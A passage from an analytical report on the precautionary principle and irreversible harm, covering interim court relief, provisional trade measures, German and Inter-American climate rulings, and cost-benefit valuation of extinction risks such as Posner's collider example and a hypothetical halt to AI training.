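The main objection to the principle is that the cost of a precaution can be just as permanent as the harm. If a power company builds a plant to capture carbon and climate change proves milder than expected, it cannot recover the money, which economists call a sunk cost. Irreversible harm is a reason to invest in cutting emissions early, while sunk costs are a reason to wait. Fisher himself wrote that in the abstract it is unclear whether uncertainty calls for earlier or later investment in cutting emissions.

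The economist Charles Kolstad compared these effects in models of greenhouse gas control published in 1996. In his analysis, the permanence of past emissions matters for today's decision only if bad news might later make society want negative emissions, meaning that it removes more greenhouse gas than it emits. Otherwise, society can respond by cutting future emissions. Sunk investment matters more directly because a company that learns it has built too much cannot get its money back. The prospect of learning more can therefore be a reason to do less now to control emissions. Society seems more likely to want negative emissions than it did in 1996, since many plans for limiting warming now rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

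In 2000 Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked more generally when the prospect of better science should make society more cautious today. Expecting to learn makes it more valuable to keep options open, which favours caution, but it also makes present risks less worrying, because people can adjust once they know more. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. In the standard case, without a constraint that makes the damage irreversible, the prospect of learning favours more precaution if that rate is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

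In its discount formula, the UK Treasury sets the same rate, μ, at 1, where the two effects cancel out. Many economists use higher values. Irreversibility adds a reason for caution, but it may not be strong enough to reverse the result. Expecting to know more later is therefore not a general argument for precaution, though it is a good one in the invented example above.

Delay can also cause deaths. Suppose the technology in the example is a medicine whose yearly benefit is lives saved. If the regulator waits, some patients the medicine would have saved will die during the test. These deaths are irreversible in both senses, so approving and waiting can both cause permanent harm.

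Even so, the two choices are not quite symmetrical. If the regulator waits a year for testing, it can still approve the medicine for everyone who needs it from then on. If it approves an unsafe medicine that permanently harms the whole population, no later decision can undo the harm. The deaths caused by the delay count in full, and in the example they are part of the 9.5 lost by waiting. They do not cancel the option value of waiting, because the regulator can still decide either way the next year.

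This answer works less well for restrictions that are hard to lift. If a ban drives the only company with the necessary skills out of business, or if its engineers move to other work, approval a year later may come too late. A regulator that wants to keep options open has to ask whether the restricted activity could start again.

### Interim relief

Courts face the same problem whenever a case takes years. Pfizer's challenge to the ban on its antibiotic lasted until 2002, and by then either the company or the public could have suffered lasting harm. A judge can deal with this by granting interim relief, a temporary order that applies until the final judgment.

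In the EU, an applicant for interim relief must show that its case is not plainly hopeless and that it would suffer serious and irreparable damage without the relief. The judge also weighs the interests on both sides. Purely financial loss usually does not count as irreparable, because a later payment can make up for it. Judges make an exception if a company might not survive. "Irreparable" here has the second meaning of irreversibility, the loss of something no payment replaces. In June 1999 the President of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend the ban on Pfizer's antibiotic, giving public health priority over the company's economic interests.

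Courts face a harder problem when both acting and waiting may cause permanent harm, as in the dispute over logging in Poland's Białowieża Forest. In July 2017 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop most felling there, with an exception for trees that endangered public safety, because nobody could restore the old trees if the European Commission later won its case. Poland replied that the felling protected the forest from bark beetles, so a pause would also do lasting damage. The Court was not persuaded that a pause until the final judgment would have that effect, and in April 2018 it ruled against Poland.

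Some American appeals courts once went further, according to Sunstein, and presumed that environmental damage was irreparable and that an injunction should follow. They made an exception if the injunction would itself harm the environment, for example by keeping loggers from removing diseased trees before an infection spread. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1987, although it added that money can seldom remedy environmental injury. In 2008 it also held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible, which is difficult when the feared disaster is rare.

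Judges have also recognised that a decision can become irreversible before any physical damage occurs. In 1989 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote about projects that officials had approved without properly studying their environmental effects. He thought a late study was worth less because officials rarely tear down what they have nearly finished building. An early injunction stops work while officials could still realistically change their decision.

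Posner once reduced this kind of decision to a formula. In a 1986 case about medical supplies, he wrote that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d.

*P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H*ₚ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff without an injunction, and *H*_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant with one. The condition is the same as in the invented example with a perfect test, with the trial as the test and the injunction as the delay. The legal and economic treatments of irreversibility are nearly the same here, though most judges who grant injunctions do not put numbers on the harms.

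### Provisional measures

Lawmakers can make a restriction provisional so that it can be revised as they learn more. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and plant and animal health allows a country to restrict imports provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The country must then look for more evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The EU's general food law of 2002 contains a similar rule, and the European Commission's guidelines require precautionary measures to stay open to revision.

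A country that ignores this duty can lose its legal justification for restricting trade. Japan used to require exporters to prove separately for each variety of certain fruits, such as apples and cherries, that a treatment killed a moth. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the rule for provisional measures did not protect this requirement, because Japan had neither sought the missing evidence nor reviewed the requirement in time. The worked example gives an economic reason for requiring countries to seek evidence, since waiting without a test was the worst choice in the table.

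A review can lead to stricter rules. When the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoids in 2013, it promised to begin reviewing new evidence within two years. The European Food Safety Authority confirmed risks to bees in 2018, and the Commission then banned all outdoor uses.

### The German climate order

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2021) dealt with an irreversible effect that builds up over decades. The Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019 required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. It set annual limits until then but included little about later years. The complainants included people living on German islands or near the coast, some of them minors.

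The claimants' most obvious argument, that the state was failing to protect them from climate change, did not succeed. The Ecologic Institute (2021), a research organisation, explains that the judges found no breach of the duty to protect life, health or property for the period up to 2030. The judges also left open whether the constitution guarantees a minimum ecological standard of living. The legislature had wide discretion, and they were not prepared to say that 55 percent was too little.

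The complaint succeeded on another ground, which was the complainants' own future freedom. The reasoning of March 2021 runs roughly as follows:

1. The German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life. The Act gives this duty a specific content by adopting the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C and, if possible, to 1.5 °C.
2. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that a temperature limit implies a limited remaining budget of emissions.
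3. An expert council had estimated Germany's budget at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. Emissions allowed until 2030 would leave less than 1 billion.
4. Nearly everything people do still causes emissions, directly or indirectly. If the budget is almost gone by 2030, the state will have to restrict their lives severely and quickly.
5. These later restrictions may well be constitutional, because protecting the climate becomes more important as warming gets worse.

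The fifth step is the most original. Someone facing a harsh restriction in 2035 could challenge it in court as disproportionate. But by then the danger will be greater and there will be no time for a milder measure, so the restriction would probably pass the test. Today's emissions therefore use up the carbon budget and weaken the protection that proportionality would otherwise give people. The judges concluded that they had to review how burdens were divided between the periods before and after 2030 while the legislature could still change the division.

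The Federal Constitutional Court announced in its press release *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) that the Act's targets violated fundamental rights because they lacked sufficient detail on reductions from 2031. The Court said the legislature should have taken precautionary steps to mitigate "major burdens", and gave it until the end of 2022 to correct the Act. Parliament acted within months, raising the 2030 target to 65 percent and bringing the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

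Buser (2021), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, describes the approach as combining the state's negative duty not to interfere with people's freedom with its positive duty to protect them from harm. The judges joined the two by treating a failure to plan as a threat of future interference. Proportionality review favours whoever bears the burden of a restriction, and this approach avoids part of that bias because people who would suffer from inaction could also point to a burden.

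Option value also supports an objection to the order. If clean technology becomes much cheaper by 2035, people may be able to give up fossil fuels without giving up much freedom, and early cuts will have cost more than necessary. Sunstein's point about richer and more knowledgeable future generations supports this objection. But a legislature that relies on technology becoming cheap risks other people's freedom, and planning can reduce that risk. The order required a reduction path after 2030 but did not fix how steep it must be, so the legislature could still respond to new evidence.

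The order also has limits as a model for other dangers because it depends on a budget that scientists can estimate, a target already in the law and a harm that grows gradually. A danger that may strike once, without warning and with unknown probability, has no comparable budget to divide between the present and the future.

### A ban without exceptions

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) went beyond the German judges by declaring some irreversible damage absolutely forbidden. Chile and Colombia had asked it what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. The Court answered in an advisory opinion, which it adopted on 29 May 2025 and delivered to the states on 3 July. An advisory opinion explains the law without deciding a dispute between parties, although the Court expects national authorities to apply its standards.

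A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is a rule of international law that no state may depart from, even by treaty, such as the bans on slavery and genocide. No international court had previously given this status to a duty not to cause irreversible damage to the climate and environment, according to the lawyer Markus Gehring's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). In 2023 the same Court had spoken only of moving progressively towards such a rule.

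The Inter-American Court of Human Rights described the prohibition in more than one way, so the exact wording matters. Point 8 of the Spanish text, *Opinión Consultiva OC-32/25* (2025), covers human conduct that, in English translation, "may irreversibly affect the interdependence and vital balance of the common ecosystem" that makes the life of species possible. The official English summary of *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025) instead describes a prohibition on causing "massive and irreversible damage to the environment".

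Under point 8, conduct may qualify if it could have the effect, whereas the summary's wording suggests that the damage must occur. The summary also requires massive damage, while point 8 does not use that word and excludes trivial cases through the idea of a vital balance. For example, a state that clears a small wood containing a unique moss causes irreversible damage but hardly affects the balance on which life depends. The examples Gehring reports from the opinion are much larger, and include the permanent loss of primary forests that help to regulate the climate, the destruction of habitats with massive loss of species, and the disruption of the planet's carbon and nitrogen cycles.

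The Court derived the prohibition from the principle of effectiveness, which requires judges to interpret rights so that they achieve their purpose. Rights to life and health do little for people if the planet cannot support them. The Court reasoned that if international law protects those rights absolutely, it must also protect the conditions on which they depend.

This reasoning is controversial. The vote on point 8 was four to three, and Verfassungsblog (2026) calls the step the opinion's "most legally audacious" in terms of the sources of law. The United Nations' International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, accepts a peremptory norm only if the international community of states as a whole has recognised it. Several states had told the International Court of Justice that climate rules lack this status. Gehring thinks that a threat to human existence justifies reading the requirement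 more flexibly. But the argument from effectiveness could support many absolute rules, since rights also depend on peace, food and working courts.

In *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernandez López*, the President of the Court, Hernández López (2025), dissented on point 8 and on the related finding that Nature itself can have rights. On Nature's rights, she argued that the American Convention protects human beings, that the Court can act only for an identified or identifiable victim, and that states would have to agree to any change. Requiring an identifiable victim is difficult for irreversible harm in general, because many of the victims will be born after it is too late to prevent the harm.

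### Whether an absolute rule avoids balancing

I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* describes the duty to avoid irreversible damage as an imperative norm. If a prohibition allows no exceptions, a state cannot defend forbidden conduct by showing that it was very profitable. The norm may therefore remove proportionality in the strict sense, depending on how judges decide what the prohibition covers.

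An absolute rule, such as the ban on torture, can require courts to judge how severe a harm is while barring them from considering the benefits of causing it. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights decided the case of Magnus Gäfgen, whom German police had threatened with pain to make him reveal where he had hidden a kidnapped boy. The judges found the threat severe enough to be inhuman treatment but not torture. They did not weigh it against the chance of saving the boy, although the officers believed that he might still be alive.

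The prohibition on irreversible damage could work in the same way. If a government planned to clear most of the Amazon, the judges would not need to ask how much the timber was worth. If it planned a dam that would flood the only valley where a certain frog lives, they would probably find that the vital balance of the common ecosystem was not at stake, and would return to the ordinary proportionality test. The hard cases lie between these. For example, a new road that opens another part of the Amazon to settlers would not destroy the forest by itself, but enough such roads might.

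In such a case, judges do much of the balancing when they define the damage. They have to decide how large the effect must be, whether to count the road alone or together with others, and how likely the damage must be before they can say that conduct "may" cause it. The opinion's summary gives no probability, so, as with Alexy's epistemic law, nobody knows how strong the evidence must be. A judge who thinks the region badly needs the road may also be slower to find the damage vital, so the benefits could influence the result without appearing in the judgment.

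The move still changes what a state has to argue. If it wants to build the road, it has to argue about the ecosystem, and a larger estimate of the economic gain does not help its case. Scientists' evidence therefore becomes more important than economists'. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights kept ordinary balancing for lesser decisions. It allows setbacks in climate policy that harm human rights if they are exceptional, necessary and proportionate.

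An absolute rule against irreversible damage helps least when every option may cause it. A country might have to choose between mining a unique seabed for battery metals and burning coal for another twenty years. If both would break the rule, the government cannot comply by refusing to act, and somebody has to compare the two kinds of damage.

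## Extinction in a cost-benefit calculation

The break-even figure for the halt in AI training uses a loss of 1,800 trillion euros, which is the value of a statistical life multiplied by the EU's population. Economists use the same method for a road scheme that would save ten lives, and few people object. When everyone may die, the analyst has to apply a price for small risks to the loss of a whole population, and also decide whom to include in that population.

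### Why the price does not scale up

The value of a statistical life is derived from payments for small risks, and it understates what people demand to accept a large one. At 4 million euros per life, a person should accept about 670,000 euros to play one round of Russian roulette, which carries a one in six chance of death. According to a Harvard Crimson article on Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner thinks most people would want much more, perhaps billions of dollars. Most people would refuse any sum for certain death, since they could not spend it.

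Income limits what people can pay to escape a large risk. Someone who earns 30,000 euros a year might give everything she has to avoid certain death, but she cannot pay 4 million. All Europeans together could not pay 1,800 trillion euros, which is about a hundred years of the EU's output.

The figure of 1,800 trillion euros works as an intermediate step, though it is neither what Europeans would accept for their extinction nor what they could pay to prevent it. At the break-even point, the halt cuts each person's risk of death by 1 in 18,000. Each would pay about 222 euros for that, and 450 million such payments come to 100 billion euros. An analyst can therefore reach the break-even figure without putting a price on extinction.

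The shortcut works only if the reduction in risk is small. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) notes that consistent models of how people value risk give a constant price per unit up to a risk of roughly 1 in 1,000. At that level, each European would pay 4,000 euros. For a measure that removed a 1 in 10 chance of extinction, the multiplication gives 400,000 euros each, which most people do not have. An analyst would instead have to ask what share of their income people would give up. This would not change the verdict on the halt, because even a tenth of one year's output is far more than 100 billion euros.

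The workers in wage studies risk dying while everyone else survives, so the studies also do not show whether people would find death worse if nobody outlived them. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, note that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have each recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because cancer is usually a more unpleasant way to die. They suggest that the same applies to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics.

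### Whose lives count

The running example counted only people in the EU, although extinction would kill everyone else too. For 8.2 billion people at 4 million euros each, the loss is 32,800 trillion euros. The halt then breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 330,000, which is about one-eighteenth of the break-even probability when only people in the EU are counted.

American officials argued over the same choice when they priced carbon emissions. It raises a further problem here because 4 million euros is a European price. People in poor countries would pay much less for the same safety because they have less money. If the average outside the EU were 1 million euros, the break-even point would be about 1 in 96,000. A single price for everyone seems fairer, since the EU is paying for the halt. If poor countries were paying instead, an analyst could defend the lower price because they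 might prefer to spend the money on fighting malaria.

Extinction would also prevent all later births. Whether that is a loss is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist. On the total view, a world is better if it contains more good lives, so a happy life that never begins counts as a loss. This implies that people should keep adding to the population even if it makes everyone somewhat poorer, as long as the new lives are good enough. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. If everyone alive freely chose to have no children, the end of humanity would then be no loss, which many people find hard to believe. Others think extinction would be terrible for a reason that does not depend on how many people would have lived, such as the waste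 of everything earlier generations built.

The value of a statistical life is based on what people are willing to pay to reduce their own risk of death, so it cannot settle how to value people who would never be born because of extinction. An analyst who assigns 4 million euros to each of those lives is making a moral assumption. The table shows the effect of this assumption, supposing that 100 million people would be born each year for the next million years if humanity survived.

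| Who counts | Loss (trillion euros) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| People in the EU | 1,800 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Everyone alive | 32,800 | 1 in 330,000 |
| Everyone alive and future people, discounted at 3% | 46,000 | 1 in 460,000 |
| The same, discounted at 0.1% | 433,000 | 1 in 4.3 million |
| The same, without discounting | 400 million | 1 in 4 billion |

At a 3 percent discount rate, counting a million years of future generations adds only about 40 percent to the estimated loss from extinction, and about 95 percent of that addition comes from people born in the first century. Without discounting, future generations outweigh everyone alive today by about 12,000 to 1. So even if an official decides that future people matter, the discount rate largely determines how much they affect the result.

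One reason for a positive discount rate, suggested by the UK Treasury's allowance for catastrophes, is that humanity may end from some cause other than AI. If the yearly chance of that is 1 in 1,000, the sum is almost the same as if it were discounted at 0.1 percent a year. The figure in the last row therefore depends on humanity being safe from nearly everything else for a million years once it has survived AI.

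### Posner's particle collider

Posner carried out a complete calculation of this kind for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which smashes atomic nuclei together. Some people feared that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of unusual matter. If the strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it could fuse with nearby nuclei and convert them into the same matter, and this would continue until the whole Earth was a dense sphere about 100 metres across. Most physicists considered each of these conditions very unlikely.

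The calculation runs as follows:

1. The research is worth $250 million a year for ten years. As Sunstein reports, Posner called this figure a "wild guess".
2. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are worth about $2.1 billion today. The collider costs $1.7 billion, so it is worth $400 million before anyone counts the danger.
3. Extinction would cost $600 trillion. Posner took 6 billion deaths, doubled the number to allow for future lives, and priced each life at $50,000.
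4. The probability is 1 in 10 million a year, which he admitted was "arbitrary". The expected loss is then $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years.
5. The collider is worth $400 million minus $500 million, or −$100 million, so nobody should have built it.

(Sunstein's review prints the benefits as $21.1 billion and the costs as $1.1 billion, which cannot give $400 million. The cost above is from Parson's review.)

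The strangest input is the $50,000 value per life. Posner accepted the usual value of a few million dollars for ordinary risks but cut it about a hundredfold for risks below one in a million. One of his reasons was that no study covers such small risks. Parson replies that no study could, because at $5 million per life the payments would be a few dollars at most. Posner also argued that people ignore tiny risks. They ignore some, but they tend to overestimate risks that are unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, and the destruction of the Earth is all three.

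The cut also has the absurd result that Posner's figure for the loss of a quarter of humanity is five times his figure for extinction. He considered an asteroid two kilometres wide that would kill 1.5 billion people. The probability of such an impact is above one in a million a year, so he valued each life at $2 million and the total loss at $3 quadrillion.

Parson points out that small changes to the inputs reverse the conclusion about the collider. The table changes one of Posner's figures at a time and keeps the others fixed.

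| Change | Expected loss over ten years | Value of the collider |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | −$100 million |
| Probability of 1 in 500 million a year | $10 million | +$390 million |
| Probability of 1 in 500,000 a year | $10 billion | −$10 billion |
| $2 million per life | $20 billion | −$20 billion |

The two alternative probabilities come from scientific teams at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and at Brookhaven. Posner chose a figure between the CERN estimate and an early draft of the Brookhaven estimate. But if the research were worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the project would only just cover its costs even with no danger.

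Physicists objected to assigning the risk any positive probability. George Brandenburg, who directed Harvard's high-energy physics laboratory, told The Harvard Crimson that he did not believe any accelerator carried such a risk. Both teams had calculated upper bounds from the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. An upper bound is the highest probability compatible with that evidence, and the true probability may be far lower. Posner probably exaggerated the danger by using something close to a bound as his estimate.

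But a risk of 1 in 500 million a year still allows for 120 expected deaths over ten years in a population of 6 billion, and few laboratories would get permission for an experiment with that expected toll. The bounds alone are therefore not enough, and the reassurance has to come from the theoretical argument that dangerous strangelets cannot form. The Earth's survival since the collider started up in 2000 adds very little, since it would almost certainly have survived even if the danger were 1 in 10 million a year.

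The Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, called the $600 trillion an unintentional *reductio ad absurdum* of Posner's approach. That is unfair if the sum is only a step towards a break-even probability. Parson's main criticism is stronger. Parson argues that the only evident way to reduce this risk is to restrict a branch of physics, and that people who disagree about doing so disagree about how much danger a society should accept for the sake of knowledge. He thinks the calculation helps frame that question but doesn't help answer it.

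### The dismal theorem

Posner's sum needed only one probability. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that an analyst who considers a whole range of possible disasters may find that the expected loss has no limit. He called this result the dismal theorem, and his main example was climate change. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows exactly how much warming will follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Scientists estimate it from limited evidence, and they also have to estimate how far the true value might lie from their best guess.
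2. This second uncertainty makes extreme values more likely than they are under the familiar bell curve. The distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. More evidence makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it.
3. Extreme warming might push consumption close to zero. In the standard economic model, losing a euro hurts more the poorer people are, and the harm grows without limit as they approach having nothing.
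4. The expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its harm. If the harm grows as fast as the probability falls, the sum never stops growing.

To illustrate the last step, suppose the harm grows tenfold each time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level.

| Consumption falls to | Harm | Thin tail: probability and expected harm | Fat tail: probability and expected harm |
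|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 1 in 100, adds 0.1 | 1 in 100, adds 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 1 in 10,000, adds 0.01 | 1 in 1,000, adds 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million, adds 0.001 | 1 in 10,000, adds 0.1 |

The total never exceeds about 0.11 with the thin tail, however many rows the analyst adds, but with the fat tail every row adds another 0.1. In Weitzman's model the probabilities fall even more slowly. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything they have today for a little more security in the future.

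An analyst can keep the expected loss finite by imposing a bound, such as a minimum level of consumption, but the size of the loss then depends on the bound. In the example, a minimum of a thousandth of present consumption gives an expected loss of 0.3, and a minimum of a millionth gives 0.6. Weitzman tied his bound to something like the value of a statistical life, applied to civilisation as a whole.

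William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He found the second condition hard to believe because it implies that society would pay almost any price to avoid an extremely small chance of ruin. In practice, people accept small risks of death for minor benefits, such as when they cross a busy road to buy a newspaper. He also pointed out that governments can cut emissions faster if the news gets worse, so the worst outcomes would require a long failure to react as well as bad luck.

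Weitzman replied that his argument did not depend on infinity. Any economist can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or capping the harm, but no data show where to set either limit, and the recommended policy may depend on that choice. He was also less confident that late corrections would work, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long.

Nordhaus was right that the theorem is not a general law about catastrophes and does not justify unlimited spending. But Weitzman's answer seriously weakens the case for relying on a single cost-benefit figure. In the running example, the loss cannot exceed the number of people counted multiplied by 4 million euros, so the result is never infinite. Even so, counting all future generations instead of only Europeans changed the break-even probability from 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 4 billion.

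### More than one catastrophe

So far this report has considered each danger, such as the collider or climate change, on its own. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that assessing dangers separately can give the wrong answer, even when an analyst knows every cost and benefit.

In their simplest example, two disasters will certainly happen on a known future date unless someone prevents them. Each would halve consumption on that date. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption today and 35 percent on that date.

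A society facing both disasters would give up as much as 40 percent of its consumption to prevent either one. Each benefit exceeds its cost, so the ordinary rule is to prevent both. But society would give up only 60 percent to prevent both, less than the sum of the two separate benefits. Once it has prevented the first disaster, preventing the second is worth only 33 percent, less than it costs.

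| Choice | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

The welfare formula makes the numbers negative, and a number closer to zero is better. Preventing only one is best, but preventing both is better than doing nothing.

Preventing the first disaster makes society richer in the future than it would otherwise have been, so the remaining disaster would hurt less. But society has also spent a lot on prevention, so spending more to prevent a second disaster would hurt more. The American Economic Association, in an account of the research for general readers, gives the example of a project to deflect asteroids. The project would be worth less if climate change stopped being a threat, even though asteroids would be just as dangerous and just as hard to deflect.

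Martin and Pindyck show that dealing with the worst danger first and then seeing what is still affordable can also fail. In their example with three catastrophes, preventing the first offers by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, and society should choose it if it could prevent only one. Preventing all three would be better than that, but the best plan is to prevent only the second and third. Whether it makes sense to accept a large danger while removing smaller ones therefore depends on what other dangers society faces.

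These effects matter only when the costs and benefits are large compared with the whole economy, or there are very many smaller projects. The halt costs a little over half a percent of the EU's yearly output, so paying for it would hardly change what the EU could afford to do about pandemics. Paying for ten or twenty such measures at once would noticeably reduce what it could afford.

The 2015 model also leaves out deaths, because its catastrophes only reduce consumption. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) adds them. In the two-disaster example, poverty caused by one disaster makes it more important to prevent the other. Other dangers can have the opposite effect when the risk is extinction. If a nuclear war is going to kill everyone in ten years, preventing extinction by AI gains people ten years at most. Reducing one extinction risk is then worth more if somebody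 also reduces the others.

### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley try to avoid most of these difficulties by leaving out the distant future. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, using official American prices and a high discount rate, already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes than governments do.

They consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They derive a risk of at least 17 percent over the next century from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. If the risk is the same in every decade, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

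Their remedy is a package that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, the monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect ten years of it to cost the United States less than $400 billion, of which AI accounts for at most $10 billion. The benefit takes six steps:

1. The package lowers the probability of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
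2. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation used for 2021, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 percent reduces it to $646 billion.
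6. About 80 percent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion.

The package passes even if the calculation leaves out foreigners and future generations. Shulman and Thornley think most of these inputs are too cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. Other countries would also benefit and could share the cost. A measure that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone but could be worthwhile for a group of countries.

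The first step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a great many worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. On their figures, it breaks even at about 1 in 1,600, or 1 in 1,300 if only living Americans count. They call 1 in 1,000 a low bar, and it may be, but it is close enough to the break-even point that someone who thinks treaties and vaccines achieve half as much would reject the package. Farber's criticism of break-even analysis applies here too.

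The case for the pandemic part of the package is stronger. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly risk of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. Pandemics on that scale have occurred about once a century, so this reduction would require preventing only one in five of them. This argument relies on observed events and doesn't require a guess about extinction. A package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even when the evidence for its parts is very different, so a careful government would examine each part separately.

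The Institute for Law & AI's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) offers an institutional explanation for why governments have not acted on a case that seems this strong. The White House office that reviews American regulations looks at rules that agencies propose. It does not ask why an agency has proposed nothing, so nobody does a cost-benefit analysis of the decision to ignore a catastrophic risk. Textbook analysis always includes doing nothing as an option, but in Washington the comparison starts only after someone writes a rule. The Institute proposes a separate review that would start with the risks themselves.

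Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving future generations out of the calculation. If their absence counts as an overwhelming loss, a government should accept extreme hardship today for even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction. It might cut pensions and medical care to fund large salaries for scientists who stop working in dangerous fields, or underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters would not put up with this for long. Policies based on what citizens would pay for their own safety rarely require much more than citizens want to give.

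This argument is convincing against a government that gives future people their full undiscounted weight, but less so against one that gives them a modest weight. Shulman and Thornley partly allow for a modest weight, since they would let governments fund refuges for rebuilding civilisation to the extent that people alive today are willing to pay for them.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

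The extreme policies that worry Shulman and Thornley are one instance of a wider problem, which is that even a tiny probability of a large enough loss outweighs every ordinary consideration. Philosophers often call methods with this property "fanatical".

In the running example with undiscounted future generations, the loss is 400 million trillion euros. Suppose somebody claims that mobile phone masts slightly disrupt international communications, and that removing one would cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. Nobody can prove such a small number wrong. Removing the mast would be worth 400 million euros, so the analyst should recommend it. Somebody else might claim that the mast makes extinction less likely by the same amount, because it helps people report emergencies. The decision would then depend on which of two worthless guesses was slightly larger, and the needs of people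 who use phones would hardly count.

If the analyst counts only people alive today, reducing the probability of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 32,800 euros, and the claim about the mast causes little trouble. This removes most of the problem only for those who accept that future generations do not count.

An analyst also cannot simply refuse to gamble. Most people would give up a measure certain to save a million lives for one with a 99 percent chance of saving a billion. They would probably also accept a cut of another hundredth of the probability if the number of lives again grew a thousandfold. After about 1,400 such exchanges, each of them reasonable, they have traded a certain million lives for less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have generalised this kind of example, showing that any theory has at least one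 unwelcome implication. It must sometimes favour absurdly long odds, sometimes turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C.

An analyst can put an upper bound on the value of any outcome, so that each additional life adds less and the total never exceeds the bound. The prospect of trillions of future people then cannot overwhelm a decision. But if the value of 100 billion lives is already close to the bound, losing 100 trillion lives counts as barely worse than losing 100 billion. The analyst must also choose the bound, and Weitzman argued that no evidence shows where it should be.

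**Ignoring negligible probabilities.** An analyst can treat any probability below, say, one in a million as zero, and so disregard the risk from the phone mast. In the running example, a reduction of 1 in 330,000 would still count, while one of 1 in 4 billion would not. But whether a probability is negligible depends on how the analyst divides up the risk. Posner's figure for the collider was 1 in 10 million a year, which is 1 in a million over ten years, so a regulator could ignore the annual risk and act on the ten-year risk. A driver's risk of dying on one short journey is also below one in a million, and an analyst who ignored it would advise her to leave her seat belt off every time, even though she might make tens of thousands of such journeys over her lifetime.

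An analyst can weight a probability by the breadth of evidence for it, giving it more weight if several independent kinds of evidence support it and very little if it rests on one speculative argument. Physical theory and the survival of the Moon both supported the safety case for the collider, while the claim about the phone mast has no such support. This approach is the closest to how sensible people treat strange warnings, and it does not require a ceiling or a cut-off.

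Requiring several kinds of evidence biases regulators towards acting on dangers that resemble earlier ones. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They think it is especially serious for advanced AI, because analysts would need to assign probabilities to some events they have not even imagined. A regulator who demanded several kinds of evidence in 1977 might not have restricted halocarbons, because the case against them then rested mainly on a plausible mechanism.

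Carpenter and colleagues suggest a way to produce more evidence about events that have never happened. One group writes detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. The details help because an underwriter can check which buildings stand nearby and who insures them, and these checks may reveal that a scenario is implausible.

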